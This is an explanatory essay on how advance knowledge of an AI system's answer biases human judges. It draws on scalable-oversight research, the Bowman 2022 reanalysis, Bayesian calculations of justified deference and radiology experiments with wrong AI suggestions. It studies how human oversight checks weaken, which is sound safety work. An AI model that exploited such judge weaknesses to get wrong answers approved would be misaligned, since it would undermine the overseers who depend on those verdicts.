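# Does knowing an AI system's answer in advance bias the person who judges it?

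## The judge, the AI system and what the judge knows beforehand

People now judge many answers from AI systems, and they often know the system's answer, or believe they can guess it, before they have looked at the question themselves. Research on medical decisions, AI safety and the use of automation bears on whether this advance knowledge biases their judgment. Below, "the judge" means the person who decides whether an AI system's answer is right.

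Suppose a judge must decide which of two sentences in Lojban, a constructed language the judge doesn't know, better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differ only in that A has *klaku* where B has *krixa*. An AI system's answer is already on the screen. The system went through the sentence part by part, translated *klaku* as "cry" and *krixa* as "scream", and chose A. The judge knows that the system is usually right on such questions. This example is slightly adapted from an experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), reported in *Confirmation bias*.

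The system's reasoning is easy to follow, but all of it depends on the meanings it gives for two words, and the judge doesn't know whether those meanings are right. The reasoning could have been just as easy to follow if the system had swapped them. The judge can look the words up, but will already know which answer a usually reliable system chose and will read the results with that in mind.

### Why people judge AI answers, and why it gets harder

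Developers need verdicts of this kind to train their models. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) lists labels, reward signals and critiques as the forms such supervision can take. Whichever form is used, a judge who approves a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give similar wrong answers in future. Developers also use verdicts to test a system. To find out how often a model's legal answers are sound, for example, they need somebody who can tell sound answers from unsound ones.

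People also judge AI output when they approve work that is about to go into use. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic also reports that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, which leaves a human to supervise, correct course and approve the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding what they approve. Similarly, in medicine, *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) cites the World Health Organization's principle that the final decision should stay with humans, and the EU AI Act makes human oversight a condition for deploying diagnostic AI once its rules for high-risk systems apply.

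Judging an AI system's answer is hard even for someone who knows the subject. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes two sources of bad judgments. People make simple mistakes because they lack time, attention or care, and better working conditions can reduce these. But people can also misjudge hard examples when they have perfect information and plenty of time, and this problem gets worse as systems become more capable than their judges. Bowman and colleagues give the example of medical advice. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a good deal of debunked research and uninformed talk from social media, and a layperson has no direct way to tell which of these an answer draws on. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with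 tasks so broad that no single expert could verify a whole answer. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before its content goes beyond what experts can understand.

Recchia and colleagues call the result a dependency trap. People most want AI's help where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but they need expert judgment to tell whether that help is any good.

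Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker judge check the work of a more capable AI system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where the term began, focused on the judge's limited time. A person cannot evaluate in detail every room a cleaning robot has cleaned, so the robot might learn from a quick answer to "is the room clean?" or an even simpler check for visible dirt. Bowman and colleagues focused instead on the judge's limited ability, and defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills. In debate, one of the proposed methods, two AI advisers argue for opposing answers before a judge.

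These methods are still at the research stage, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using them in production. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers do increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and the people in charge may struggle to verify that oversight as a result. Even with an AI judge, therefore, a person still has to assess the judge's verdicts.

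### What "in advance" means

Every judge has to see the answer at some point, so knowing it in advance means seeing it before forming a view or before gathering evidence. In the experiment that supplied the Lojban question, Recchia and colleagues had judges use a slider to rate how probable each option was, then reveal the AI's answer, then search the web for about twenty minutes. The judges formed a view before they saw the answer, but a view on Lojban from someone who knows none is little more than a guess, and they did all their research after seeing the AI's answer.

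*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software that AI systems build and test, describes a reviewer's independence from the machine as wearing away with exposure. It recommends that reviewers reach a judgment before they see the machine's. That advice is only about order, so it doesn't cover a judge who never sees the answer but has a fair idea of what it would be, or who knows only how well the system usually does. The table compares these possibilities.

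| What the judge has beforehand | In the Lojban case | In other work |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, seen first (answer-first order) | The AI's choice of A is on the screen when the judge first reads the question. | A pathologist opens a tissue image that already carries the software's estimate. |
| The answer, seen after the judge's own view (judge-first order) | The judge records 60% for B, then reveals the AI's choice of A. | The pathologist writes down an estimate, then opens the software's. |
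| An answer expected but unseen (expectation) | The AI's answer stays hidden, but the judge has seen the system use *klaku* for "cry" before and assumes it would pick A. | An evaluator who must find out whether a model shares its developer's aims has not asked the model, but assumes it would claim to. |
| The track record only | The judge knows that the system gets three in four such questions right, and has no idea which option it would pick. | A hospital gives the pathologist the software's error rates before the first case. |

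A track record alone cannot push the Lojban judge towards A or B. It can only determine how much weight the judge gives an answer once there is one. The reliability prior is the judge's belief, before seeing the case, about how often the system is right. It may differ a good deal from the true rate. Expectation requires both a reliability prior and a guess at the system's answer, so it can go wrong in two ways. The system might not have given the answer the judge guessed, and even if it did, that answer might be wrong.

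Recchia and colleagues call the effect of an expected answer "implicit consultancy". The name comes from consultancy, a set-up in which a single AI adviser argues to the judge for one answer. The researchers think even highly trained judges may be susceptible to this effect, because someone assessing a system that is competent at nearly everything may assume it is also competent, or trustworthy, in the one respect they are examining.

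In practice, judges learn the model's answer and its track record together, and writers on the subject don't always distinguish between the two. The 2025 text warns that merely being aware of the model's response to a hard question may bias a judge too much for an oversight method to work well. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the same paper, is concerned instead with the judge's awareness that the model generally gives true answers. Every judge in the two randomised groups of the main experiment had both kinds of knowledge, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

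### Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias

Suppose a pathologist has to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The true share is 40%. The software shows 70%, and the pathologist writes down 60%. At least three biases could have produced the 60% estimate.

The bias could be anchoring, in which a judgment drifts towards a value seen earlier, even when that value carries no information. The pathologist starts from the software's figure of 70, adjusts downwards, and stops too soon. It could also be automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output without paying enough attention to contrary information. The pathologist then assumes that the software counted properly, glances at the sample, and takes a little off for caution. A third possibility is confirmation bias, in which people seek or weigh evidence in ways that favour what they already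 believe. The pathologist may then examine the sample at length but, believing that the share is high, linger over the dense patches and dismiss the sparse ones as untypical.

The figure of 60% alone is compatible with all three explanations, or with a mixture, so telling them apart requires changing the situation. If the pathologist knew that the 70 came from a random number generator, anchoring should still pull the estimate towards it, but the other two biases should have little effect. If the 70 came from a colleague with the same track record as the software, a bias specific to machines should weaken. More time at the microscope should help a pathologist who had barely looked, but it might not help one who is looking for support for a high figure, and could even make that person surer of it.

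Automation bias has the most detailed literature. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the usual division into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. A pathologist who overlooks a tumour because the software left that region unmarked has made an error of omission without accepting any stated answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and military systems and traced over-reliance to how people divide their limited attention. On that account, people are most likely to skip the independent check when they have a lot else to think about.

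*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measures automation bias using a proposal from a review by Goddard and colleagues, which is to count the cases in which a person abandons a correct first judgment for a wrong output from the system. This is only possible when the judge answers before seeing the output, because the first judgment has to be recorded. The count also includes more than automation bias, since a judge might drop a correct hunch because of anchoring, or because the system is right more often than the judge's hunches are.

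Recchia and colleagues observe that researchers have studied automation bias and confirmation bias widely in human–computer interaction but rarely in scalable oversight. Much of what follows therefore applies findings about pathologists, annotators and users of decision aids to people who oversee AI models, and it is uncertain how well those findings transfer.

### Probability, odds and log-odds

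Whether a judge has moved too far towards an AI's answer depends on how far they should have moved, which we can express precisely using odds and log-odds. To practise stating their uncertainty, participants in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues considered a bag with eight balls marked A and two marked B. The probability of drawing an A is 80%. The odds for A are the probability for it divided by the probability against it, which here is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, or 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.39.

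| Probability of A | Odds for A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.10 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

On the log-odds scale, going from 50% to 75% is the same size step as going from 75% to 90%, because each multiplies the odds by three. Complete certainty has infinite log-odds, so Recchia and colleagues treat any answer above 99% as 99% and any below 1% as 1%.

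Evidence enters through the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule for combining it with what one believed before is short:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

log-odds after = log-odds before + log of the likelihood ratio

The Lojban judge starts with no idea which option is correct, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose the system is right 75% of the time, whichever option is correct, and it answers A. It would give that answer with probability 0.75 if A is correct and 0.25 if B is, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of 3. The judge should now give A odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. The judge then finds a Lojban speaker who objects to sentence A, and thinks such an objection is four times as likely if A is wrong as if it is right. The objection therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, and the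 odds become 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, a probability of about 43%. In log-odds, the sum is 0 + 1.10 − 1.39 = −0.29. The judge should lean slightly towards B, even though a system that is usually right chose A.

The multiplication is valid only if the second piece of evidence is independent of the first, given which option is correct. If the speaker had taken the objection from another AI system with the same training, or if the judge had found it only by following the first system's leads, the simple product could be badly wrong.

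Each of the three biases corresponds to a different error in this sum. A judge with automation bias leaves out the −1.39 or gives it too little weight. A judge with confirmation bias changes the term itself, for example by deciding that the objection is a quibble about style and counting it as neutral, or even as support for A. A judge with anchoring bias adds a nonzero amount where the likelihood ratio is 1 and the correct amount is zero.

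A judge can be right to move towards the AI's answer. Adopting an answer because the system gave it is deference, which becomes inappropriate when it goes beyond what the judge's evidence about the system and the case warrants. If a judge knows only that the system is right three times in four, seeing its answer justifies raising their confidence in it from 50% to 75%. Raising it to 90% would be twice the justified change, measured in log-odds.

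## When following the AI's answer is reasonable and when it is a mistake

### How far an answer should move the judge

Judges usually have some leaning before they see the AI's answer. Suppose the Lojban judge gives A a 55% chance, perhaps because one of the words looks faintly familiar, and then sees the answer of a system that is right 75% of the time. The judge's initial odds for A are 55 to 45, or about 1.22. If the system chose A, the judge should multiply those odds by 3, which gives 3.67, or a probability of about 79%. If the system chose B, the judge should divide them by 3, which gives 0.41, or about 29% for A and 71% for B.

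In the second case, the judge is now fairly confident in the option that seemed less likely at first. Even this reversal doesn't prove bias, because a judge who refused to change their mind would be ignoring good evidence. The table shows the justified change in confidence for several starting points.

| Judge's probability for A beforehand | After the system chooses A | After the system chooses B |
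|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 55% | 79% | 29% |
| 70% | 88% | 44% |
| 80% | 92% | 57% |
| 90% | 96% | 75% |

On a question with two options, a judge should switch to the system's answer only if their initial confidence in their own answer is lower than the system's accuracy. If the system is right 75% of the time, a judge who starts out 70% confident in A should switch to B when the system chooses B. A judge who starts out 80% confident should stay with A, but with much less confidence.

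All of this assumes that the system's 75% accuracy holds for the question being judged. That figure is an average, and the system may do worse on the questions the judge finds hard. If it gets only 60% of those right, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The judge who is 55% confident in A should then move to only 65% if the system chooses A, and to 55% for B if it chooses B. A judge who knows only the overall figure can apply the rule correctly and still move too far.

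### Is it anchoring bias?

Researchers sometimes infer a bias from the fact that people followed wrong advice, without working out how useful the advice was to them. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects to one such inference by Rastogi and colleagues (2022). In their two experiments, online workers saw a student's background and habits along with an AI model's prediction, and predicted whether the student would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases to match that figure, although its accuracy on the test data was about 66%. In the first experiment, they also reversed eight of the model's predictions over 36 test cases, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. Workers who had 25 seconds for each case disagreed with the reversed predictions more often than workers who had less time, and the researchers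 concluded that extra time weakens anchoring.

The second experiment included a group that worked without the model. On the cases the model got wrong, this group did better than the groups that saw its predictions, which Rastogi and colleagues took as evidence of harm from anchoring bias. Collins replies that this result was inevitable unless the workers ignored the model completely, which they had no reason to do. Where the model was right, the groups that saw its predictions did better than the unaided group. Conditions that made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, so overall accuracy hardly differed between conditions.

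An answer from a system with 85% accuracy has a likelihood ratio of about 5.7. A worker who is 70% sure that a student will pass, and then sees the model predict "fail", should become only 29% sure of a pass and follow the model. In the second experiment, the model's real accuracy was around 60%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Had the workers known that, the same worker should have remained 61% sure of a pass and kept that answer. Following the model was a mistake only because the researchers had given the workers a false accuracy figure, so the workers were deceived rather than biased.

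Collins contrasts this with the classic experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1974), who spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65 and then asked people what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The wheel carried no information about the United Nations, whereas an AI prediction usually carries some information about the case.

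To answer the objection, researchers would have to show that people changed their estimates more than the information they were given could justify. They could ask each worker for a probability before showing the prediction, ask how accurate the worker believes the model to be, and compare the worker's actual change with the change calculated from those two answers. They could also test how much weight workers gave to facts the model lacked. In the second experiment, workers could see a student's study hours, social hours and enrolment in educational support, but the model had no data on any of these. The model's prediction is no reason to give those facts less weight. If workers gave them less weight when they saw the prediction than when they didn't, they were biased even by Collins's standard.

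The objection therefore removes a bad argument for bias, but it doesn't show that the workers were unbiased. Collins suggests that people usually move too little toward the AI's answer. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people and AI working together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Recchia and colleagues add that, in the same analysis, teams typically did worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger, and better than either partner alone where the human was stronger. They also note that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. Where the AI is stronger, people would have scored higher by copying it. But someone who copies every answer will never catch a wrong one, and catching wrong answers is often the reason for having a judge.

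### Inappropriate deference and under-reliance

Deference is inappropriate when the judge gives the system's answer a higher probability than the odds calculation supports. If the judge gives only a verdict, and both kinds of error are equally bad, inappropriate deference means accepting an answer that is less than 50% likely to be correct given the judge's evidence. Under-reliance means rejecting an answer that is more than 50% likely to be correct given the same evidence.

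Both definitions depend on the evidence the judge had, not on which answer turned out to be correct. Research on decision aids usually defines reliance errors by whether the advice was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives the common usage, in which over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Recchia and colleagues use the phrase "inappropriate deference" without defining it.

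Measuring reliance by outcomes and measuring it against the evidence the judge had can give opposite results. Suppose a judge is 70% sure of their own answer on every question, and right 70% of the time, and works with a system that is right 75% of the time. Whenever the two disagree, the judge should go with the system because it is right more often. The judge will then accept every wrong answer the system gives, which is the worst possible over-reliance when measured by outcomes, even though the judge never deferred more than the evidence warranted.

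An outcome measure is still useful to people who depend on the verdicts, because a wrong answer does the same damage whether or not the judge had good reason to accept it. But it can't show whether the judge reasoned badly or lacked the information to do better, and more careful reasoning might help only in the first case.

### Why overall accuracy is not enough

In an invented example, a system answers 1,000 two-option questions, getting 750 right and 250 wrong. Judges who see its answers accept 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Judges who answer the same questions without seeing its answers agree with 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones.

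| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% system, answer shown | 675 of 750 | 100 of 250 | 77.5% |
| 75% system, answer not shown | 600 of 750 | 150 of 250 | 75% |
| 95% system, answer shown | 855 of 950 | 20 of 50 | 87.5% |
| 95% system, answer not shown | 760 of 950 | 30 of 50 | 79% |

With the system that is right 75% of the time, seeing the answer raises the judges' accuracy from 75% to 77.5% but cuts the share of errors they catch from 60% to 40%. Per thousand questions, they accept 75 more right answers and 50 more wrong ones. Reporting accuracy alone would show a modest improvement and hide the increase in accepted errors.

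The more accurate the system, the less its errors affect the judges' overall accuracy. With the 95% system, seeing the answer raises judges' accuracy by 8.5 points, even though they still catch 60% of errors without the answer and only 40% with it. Judges who always accepted the system's answer would score 95%, well above either group, but would catch none of its errors. If the system were right less than two thirds of the time, the same judges would be less accurate if they saw its answers. An experiment with one system therefore can't establish whether seeing the answer helps with another.

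Whether judges should see the AI's answer first depends on how much damage each kind of error does. With the 75% system, judges who see the answer accept 75 more right answers but also 50 more wrong ones. They do better without seeing it if accepting a wrong answer does more than one and a half times the damage of rejecting a right one. With the 95% system, they accept 95 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones, so accepting a wrong answer would have to do more than nine and a half times the damage for the same to be true.

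These figures don't establish that the judges deferred inappropriately. The judges accept 60% of the wrong answers, but they may have had little evidence of their own in those cases. They also reject 10% of the right answers, which may or may not be under-reliance, depending on what evidence they had.

### How reasonable deference spoils an independent check

A second opinion is valuable because it can differ from the first. If the judge who is right 70% of the time and the system that is right 75% of the time make their errors independently, both are right on 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of questions and both are wrong on 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%. They agree on 60% of questions, and when they agree they are right 52.5 / 60 = 87.5% of the time. A developer who sees them agree can be much more confident than the system's record alone would justify.

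If the judge copies the system, they agree on every question and are both right 75% of the time. The developer learns nothing from the judge's approval and may not realise it. Copying only some answers still makes the judge's approval less informative. A judge who copies on a random half of the questions and answers the other half independently will agree with the system 80% of the time, and when they agree, the answer will be right about 80% of the time.

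Copying the system's answer may be reasonable. This judge is never more than 70% sure of their own view, so the best verdict they can give is always the system's. Deferring makes each verdict more likely to be correct, but it makes the set of verdicts useless as a check. Recording the judge's probabilities would preserve more information, because their confidence in the system's verdict should be about 88% where their own view matched it and 56% where it did not. That difference is lost on a form where the only options are "correct" and "incorrect".

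When judges lose their independence, it also becomes harder to notice that a system has got worse. In the invented example, judges who see the answers of the 75% system approve 82.5% of them. If the system's accuracy fell to 50% and the judges went on accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would approve 75%. Approval would fall by 7.5 percentage points for a 25-point fall in accuracy, compared with 10 points among judges who had not seen the answers. If judges always deferred to the system, approval would stay at 100%.

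Keeping the answer from the judge doesn't guarantee independence either. A judge and a system that learned from the same misleading textbook will make some of the same mistakes. If they were wrong together on 15% of questions instead of 7.5%, with the same individual accuracies, the answers they agreed on would be right only 80% of the time.

### Could deference explain an early success?

This problem bears on one of the first experiments in scalable oversight. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested whether people could get better answers out of an unreliable chat assistant than it gave by itself. The four-option questions came from two collections. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for exams, from school to professional level. QuALITY tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story.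 Each collection had five participants, and the researchers left out one from each group who did far better without help than the others.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

Bowman and colleagues credited much of this gain to the way participants questioned the assistant. Participants asked for definitions and single facts before asking about the whole question, asked separately whether each option was true or false, and cleared the conversation between attempts to check whether the assistant's answers stayed consistent. The researchers did not claim that chatting is enough to oversee more capable systems, and they noted that participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident.

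Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and suggested that participants had instead answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. A team can beat both of its members this way without anyone evaluating an argument. On MMLU, participants typed an average of 4.52 messages before a right answer and 5.60 before a wrong one, and they did best on questions where they typed none. If questioning the model had exposed its errors, one might expect longer conversations to have ended better.

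A rough calculation shows that the strategy could produce a score close to what participants achieved. If people guess among four options when they don't know, an unaided score of 57.2% means they knew about 43% of the MMLU answers. Deferring on the remaining 57% to a model that is right 57.2% of the time would bring the total to 75.6%, close to the 75.4% that participants scored. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72.0%, nearly five points below the actual result. The match on MMLU may be partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the model does as well on the questions they can't answer as on the rest. If the model did worse on those questions, participants must have contributed something beyond deferring to it.

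The evidence from conversation length is weaker, because hard questions could have caused both the long conversations and the wrong answers. A participant who faces an obscure question in law may ask it several ways, get inconsistent replies, and still end up wrong. That participant may have been scrutinising the assistant closely rather than deferring to it. Recchia and colleagues report no test that adjusts for the difficulty of the question.

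On QuALITY, conversations were about equally long before right and wrong answers, at 4.53 and 4.54 messages. This doesn't rule out the rival explanation, even though QuALITY has hard questions too, because the five-minute limit left little room for a conversation to grow. Recchia and colleagues give a different reason for expecting no pattern there, which is that nobody could know the answer to a question about a story they had not had time to read. They also concede that their proposed strategy does not account for the gain on QuALITY. When the experiment was repeated with a stronger model, the gap on MMLU widened to 3.61 messages against 5.80. That doesn't settle which explanation is right, because with a stronger model the wrong answers would be mainly on the hardest questions, so both explanations predict some such gap.

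The average message counts also don't fit the simplest version of the strategy, in which people answer from their own knowledge or else accept the model's first reply. Someone doing that would send at most one message, but participants averaged more than four, even when they answered correctly. They may have deferred to the model eventually, but usually not after its first reply.

The same design allows better tests. Four people answered every question, so researchers could hold difficulty fixed by comparing those who got a question right with those who got the same question wrong. If shorter conversations were still associated with right answers, difficulty could not be the cause. To test the deferring half of the strategy, researchers could count how often participants overruled the assistant when it settled on a wrong answer. Frequent and well-placed overruling would be evidence of real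 oversight.

The deference explanation is plausible for much of the MMLU gain, but it is unproven. If it is correct, the gain would shrink as models improve, because it comes entirely from questions that people answer correctly and the model gets wrong. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the strategy would add about two points at most, compared with 18 in the calculation above. In a later experiment by Recchia and colleagues, on questions that few laypeople could answer unaided, people with an assistant scored below the model alone.

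### Measures of appropriate reliance

Bowman and colleagues reported accuracy and confidence, neither of which can show how participants treated the assistant's wrong answers. Many experiments on AI advice now use measures that show this. The table lists the main ones and how many of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used each.

| Measure | What researchers count | Studies | Separates right from wrong AI answers? |
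|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct final verdicts among all verdicts | 16 | No |
| Agreement fraction | Final verdicts that match the system's answer | 8 | No |
| Switch fraction | Initial disagreements in which the judge goes over to the system | 8 | No |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Correct final verdicts among those disagreements | 5 | No |
| Over-reliance | Wrong answers from the system that the judge accepts | 13 | Yes |
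| Under-reliance | Right answers from the system that the judge rejects | 8 | Yes |
| Relative AI reliance | Where the judge was wrong at first and the system right, how often the judge switches | 10 | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance | Where the judge was right at first and the system wrong, how often the judge stays put | 9 | Yes |

Two judges can switch to the system's answer equally often but differ greatly in how well they choose when to switch. The 70% judge and the 75% system disagree on 400 of 1,000 questions, with the system right on 225 and the judge initially right on 175. Suppose one judge switches on 180 of the 225 questions and 70 of the 175. Another also switches on 250 of the 400, but chooses them at random. Both have a switch fraction of 62.5%, and their final answers agree with the system's on 85% of all questions. The first judge has a relative AI reliance of 80% and a relative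 self-reliance of 60%, compared with expected values of 62.5% and 37.5% for the second.

The two relative measures have to be read together. A judge who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who never switches scores the reverse. A judge who switches at random, at any rate, gets scores that add up to about 100%. The scores of the first judge discussed earlier add up to 140%, which is a sign that this judge can tell good advice from bad.

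Over-reliance is easier to record, but measuring it requires a baseline. Some researchers count a judge as over-reliant whenever the final verdict matches a wrong answer from the system, even if the judge would have made the same mistake alone. In the invented example above, judges who saw the system's answers accepted 60% of the wrong ones, but judges who didn't see them made the same mistakes 40% of the time. Seeing the answers therefore accounts for only 20 of the 60 percentage points.

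The relative measures avoid this problem by leaving out every question on which the judge and the system agreed from the start. This is possible only if the judge answers once before seeing the advice, as people did in 20 of the 22 studies. If the judge sees the system's answer first, like the pathologist whose image arrives with an estimate on it, researchers cannot calculate these measures and need a comparison group that works without the answer.

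Even the measures that separate right from wrong answers count outcomes, so none of them detects inappropriate deference as defined above. The judge who is always 70% sure and sensibly follows a 75%-accurate system every time has a relative self-reliance of zero. To detect inappropriate deference, researchers need the judge's probabilities before and after seeing the system's answer, and the judge's evidence about the system's accuracy.

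## What seeing a wrong answer does to a judge's verdict

To measure the effect of a wrong answer, researchers need cases where they know the right one. Radiology has many, because biopsies, later scans or agreement among specialists can establish what an image contained. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which records how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers simulated the AI, so they could choose when it would be wrong. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

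| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the image was.

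The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones but included no unaided readings. The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists therefore presumably combines a gain in accuracy from right suggestions with a loss from wrong ones. If they would have rated half of the mammograms correctly by themselves, each effect was about 30 points. If they would have rated 75% correctly, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 55 points and right ones raised it by only five. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder or easier than the other 28.

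### The same readers with and without the AI

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in weakened artery walls, in 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with commercial detection software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The software made at least one false mark on ten of the scans and only correct marks on the other ten. The radiologists rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm).

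The false marks had a large effect on the three least experienced readers. In 19 of 30 readings without the software, they gave the falsely marked places a rating of 1. With the software, they did so in seven. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the software and nine times without it. Ratings of 1 fell from 18 to 14 among three board-certified radiologists, which could easily be chance, and stayed at 19 among three specialist neuroradiologists.

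Some of this movement may have been sensible. A reader who goes from "certainly not" to "likely not" because good software has marked something still reaches the right verdict. Kim and colleagues counted only ratings of 3 or 4 as reporting an aneurysm. By that measure, the inexperienced readers' specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom they correctly cleared, fell from 81% without the software to 66% with it, though with so few readings the drop could be chance. The same readers found every aneurysm with the software and only 69% without it, so the software prevented many missed aneurysms but led to more unnecessary follow-up.

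*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, by Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), found a smaller effect in a larger group. In the study, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for injuries and disease in X-rays of the arm and hand. Each participant received three examinations, chosen at random from a set of 21. They judged the images unaided, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The AI was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations, in one case with 99.3% confidence.

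| Accuracy | Before any AI feedback | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% |
| Everyone, AI wrong | 62.3% | 57.5% |
| Everyone, AI right | 49.2% | 62.6% |

Only the improvement with correct diagnoses was statistically significant. This doesn't show that the wrong ones were harmless, because participants made only 92 final decisions on examinations the AI had misread. Many also viewed the X-rays on a phone. Participants also had reasons not to follow the AI. They had already committed themselves to a view, which the next section discusses, and the AI was so poor that their average trust in it fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

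The radiography results also show how comparing cases the AI got right with cases it got wrong can mislead. Before seeing the AI's diagnosis, participants were 13 points more accurate on the examinations it would get wrong. After they saw it, accuracy rose by 13 points where the AI was right, to 62.6%, and fell by five where it was wrong, to 57.5%. Those changes differ by 18 points, but the gap in final accuracy is only about five. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, cases of unequal difficulty could have distorted the gap in either direction.

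A wrong answer may be more persuasive when it is nearly right. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) reports a test of such errors by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI recommendations, and then with recommendations and heatmaps, with at least a month between rounds. Without telling them, the researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. Radiologists who saw an altered recommendation before deciding followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). Those who saw it after a first reading switched from a correct assessment to the altered one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

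Some of those 65 errors would probably have happened without the bad advice. The radiologists' unaided accuracy was 86.2% on mammograms with unaltered recommendations, and neighbouring categories are easy to confuse. With heatmaps, the two counts roughly halved, to 32 and 31. But the radiologists saw heatmaps only in the last round, their third reading of the images, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

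### When the AI marks nothing

An AI system can also mislead by leaving a cancer unmarked. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases unaided while cameras tracked their eyes, and judged them again six weeks later with commercial AI software. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 cancer-free cases in which it had marked something.

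On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. On the cases it falsely marked, their median specificity (the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%.

One example suggests why a false mark might help readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), a report on the published paper, includes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the software. The software marked three areas but scored them only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100 for suspicion. When the readers could see these scores, only two marked anything. The low scores may have reassured the others, even though the researchers classed the software's marks as errors.

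Both results could also occur if readers became generally less willing to call women back in the second round. They would then miss more cancers and wrongly alarm fewer healthy women, regardless of the software. Everyone read unaided first, so the experiment can't separate the software's influence from the effect of a second reading. The eye tracking offers some support for reduced attention. When readers looked at the missed cancers, their gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the software and 0.47 without it, though that difference seems small beside a 32-point fall in sensitivity.

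### Wrong advice from language models

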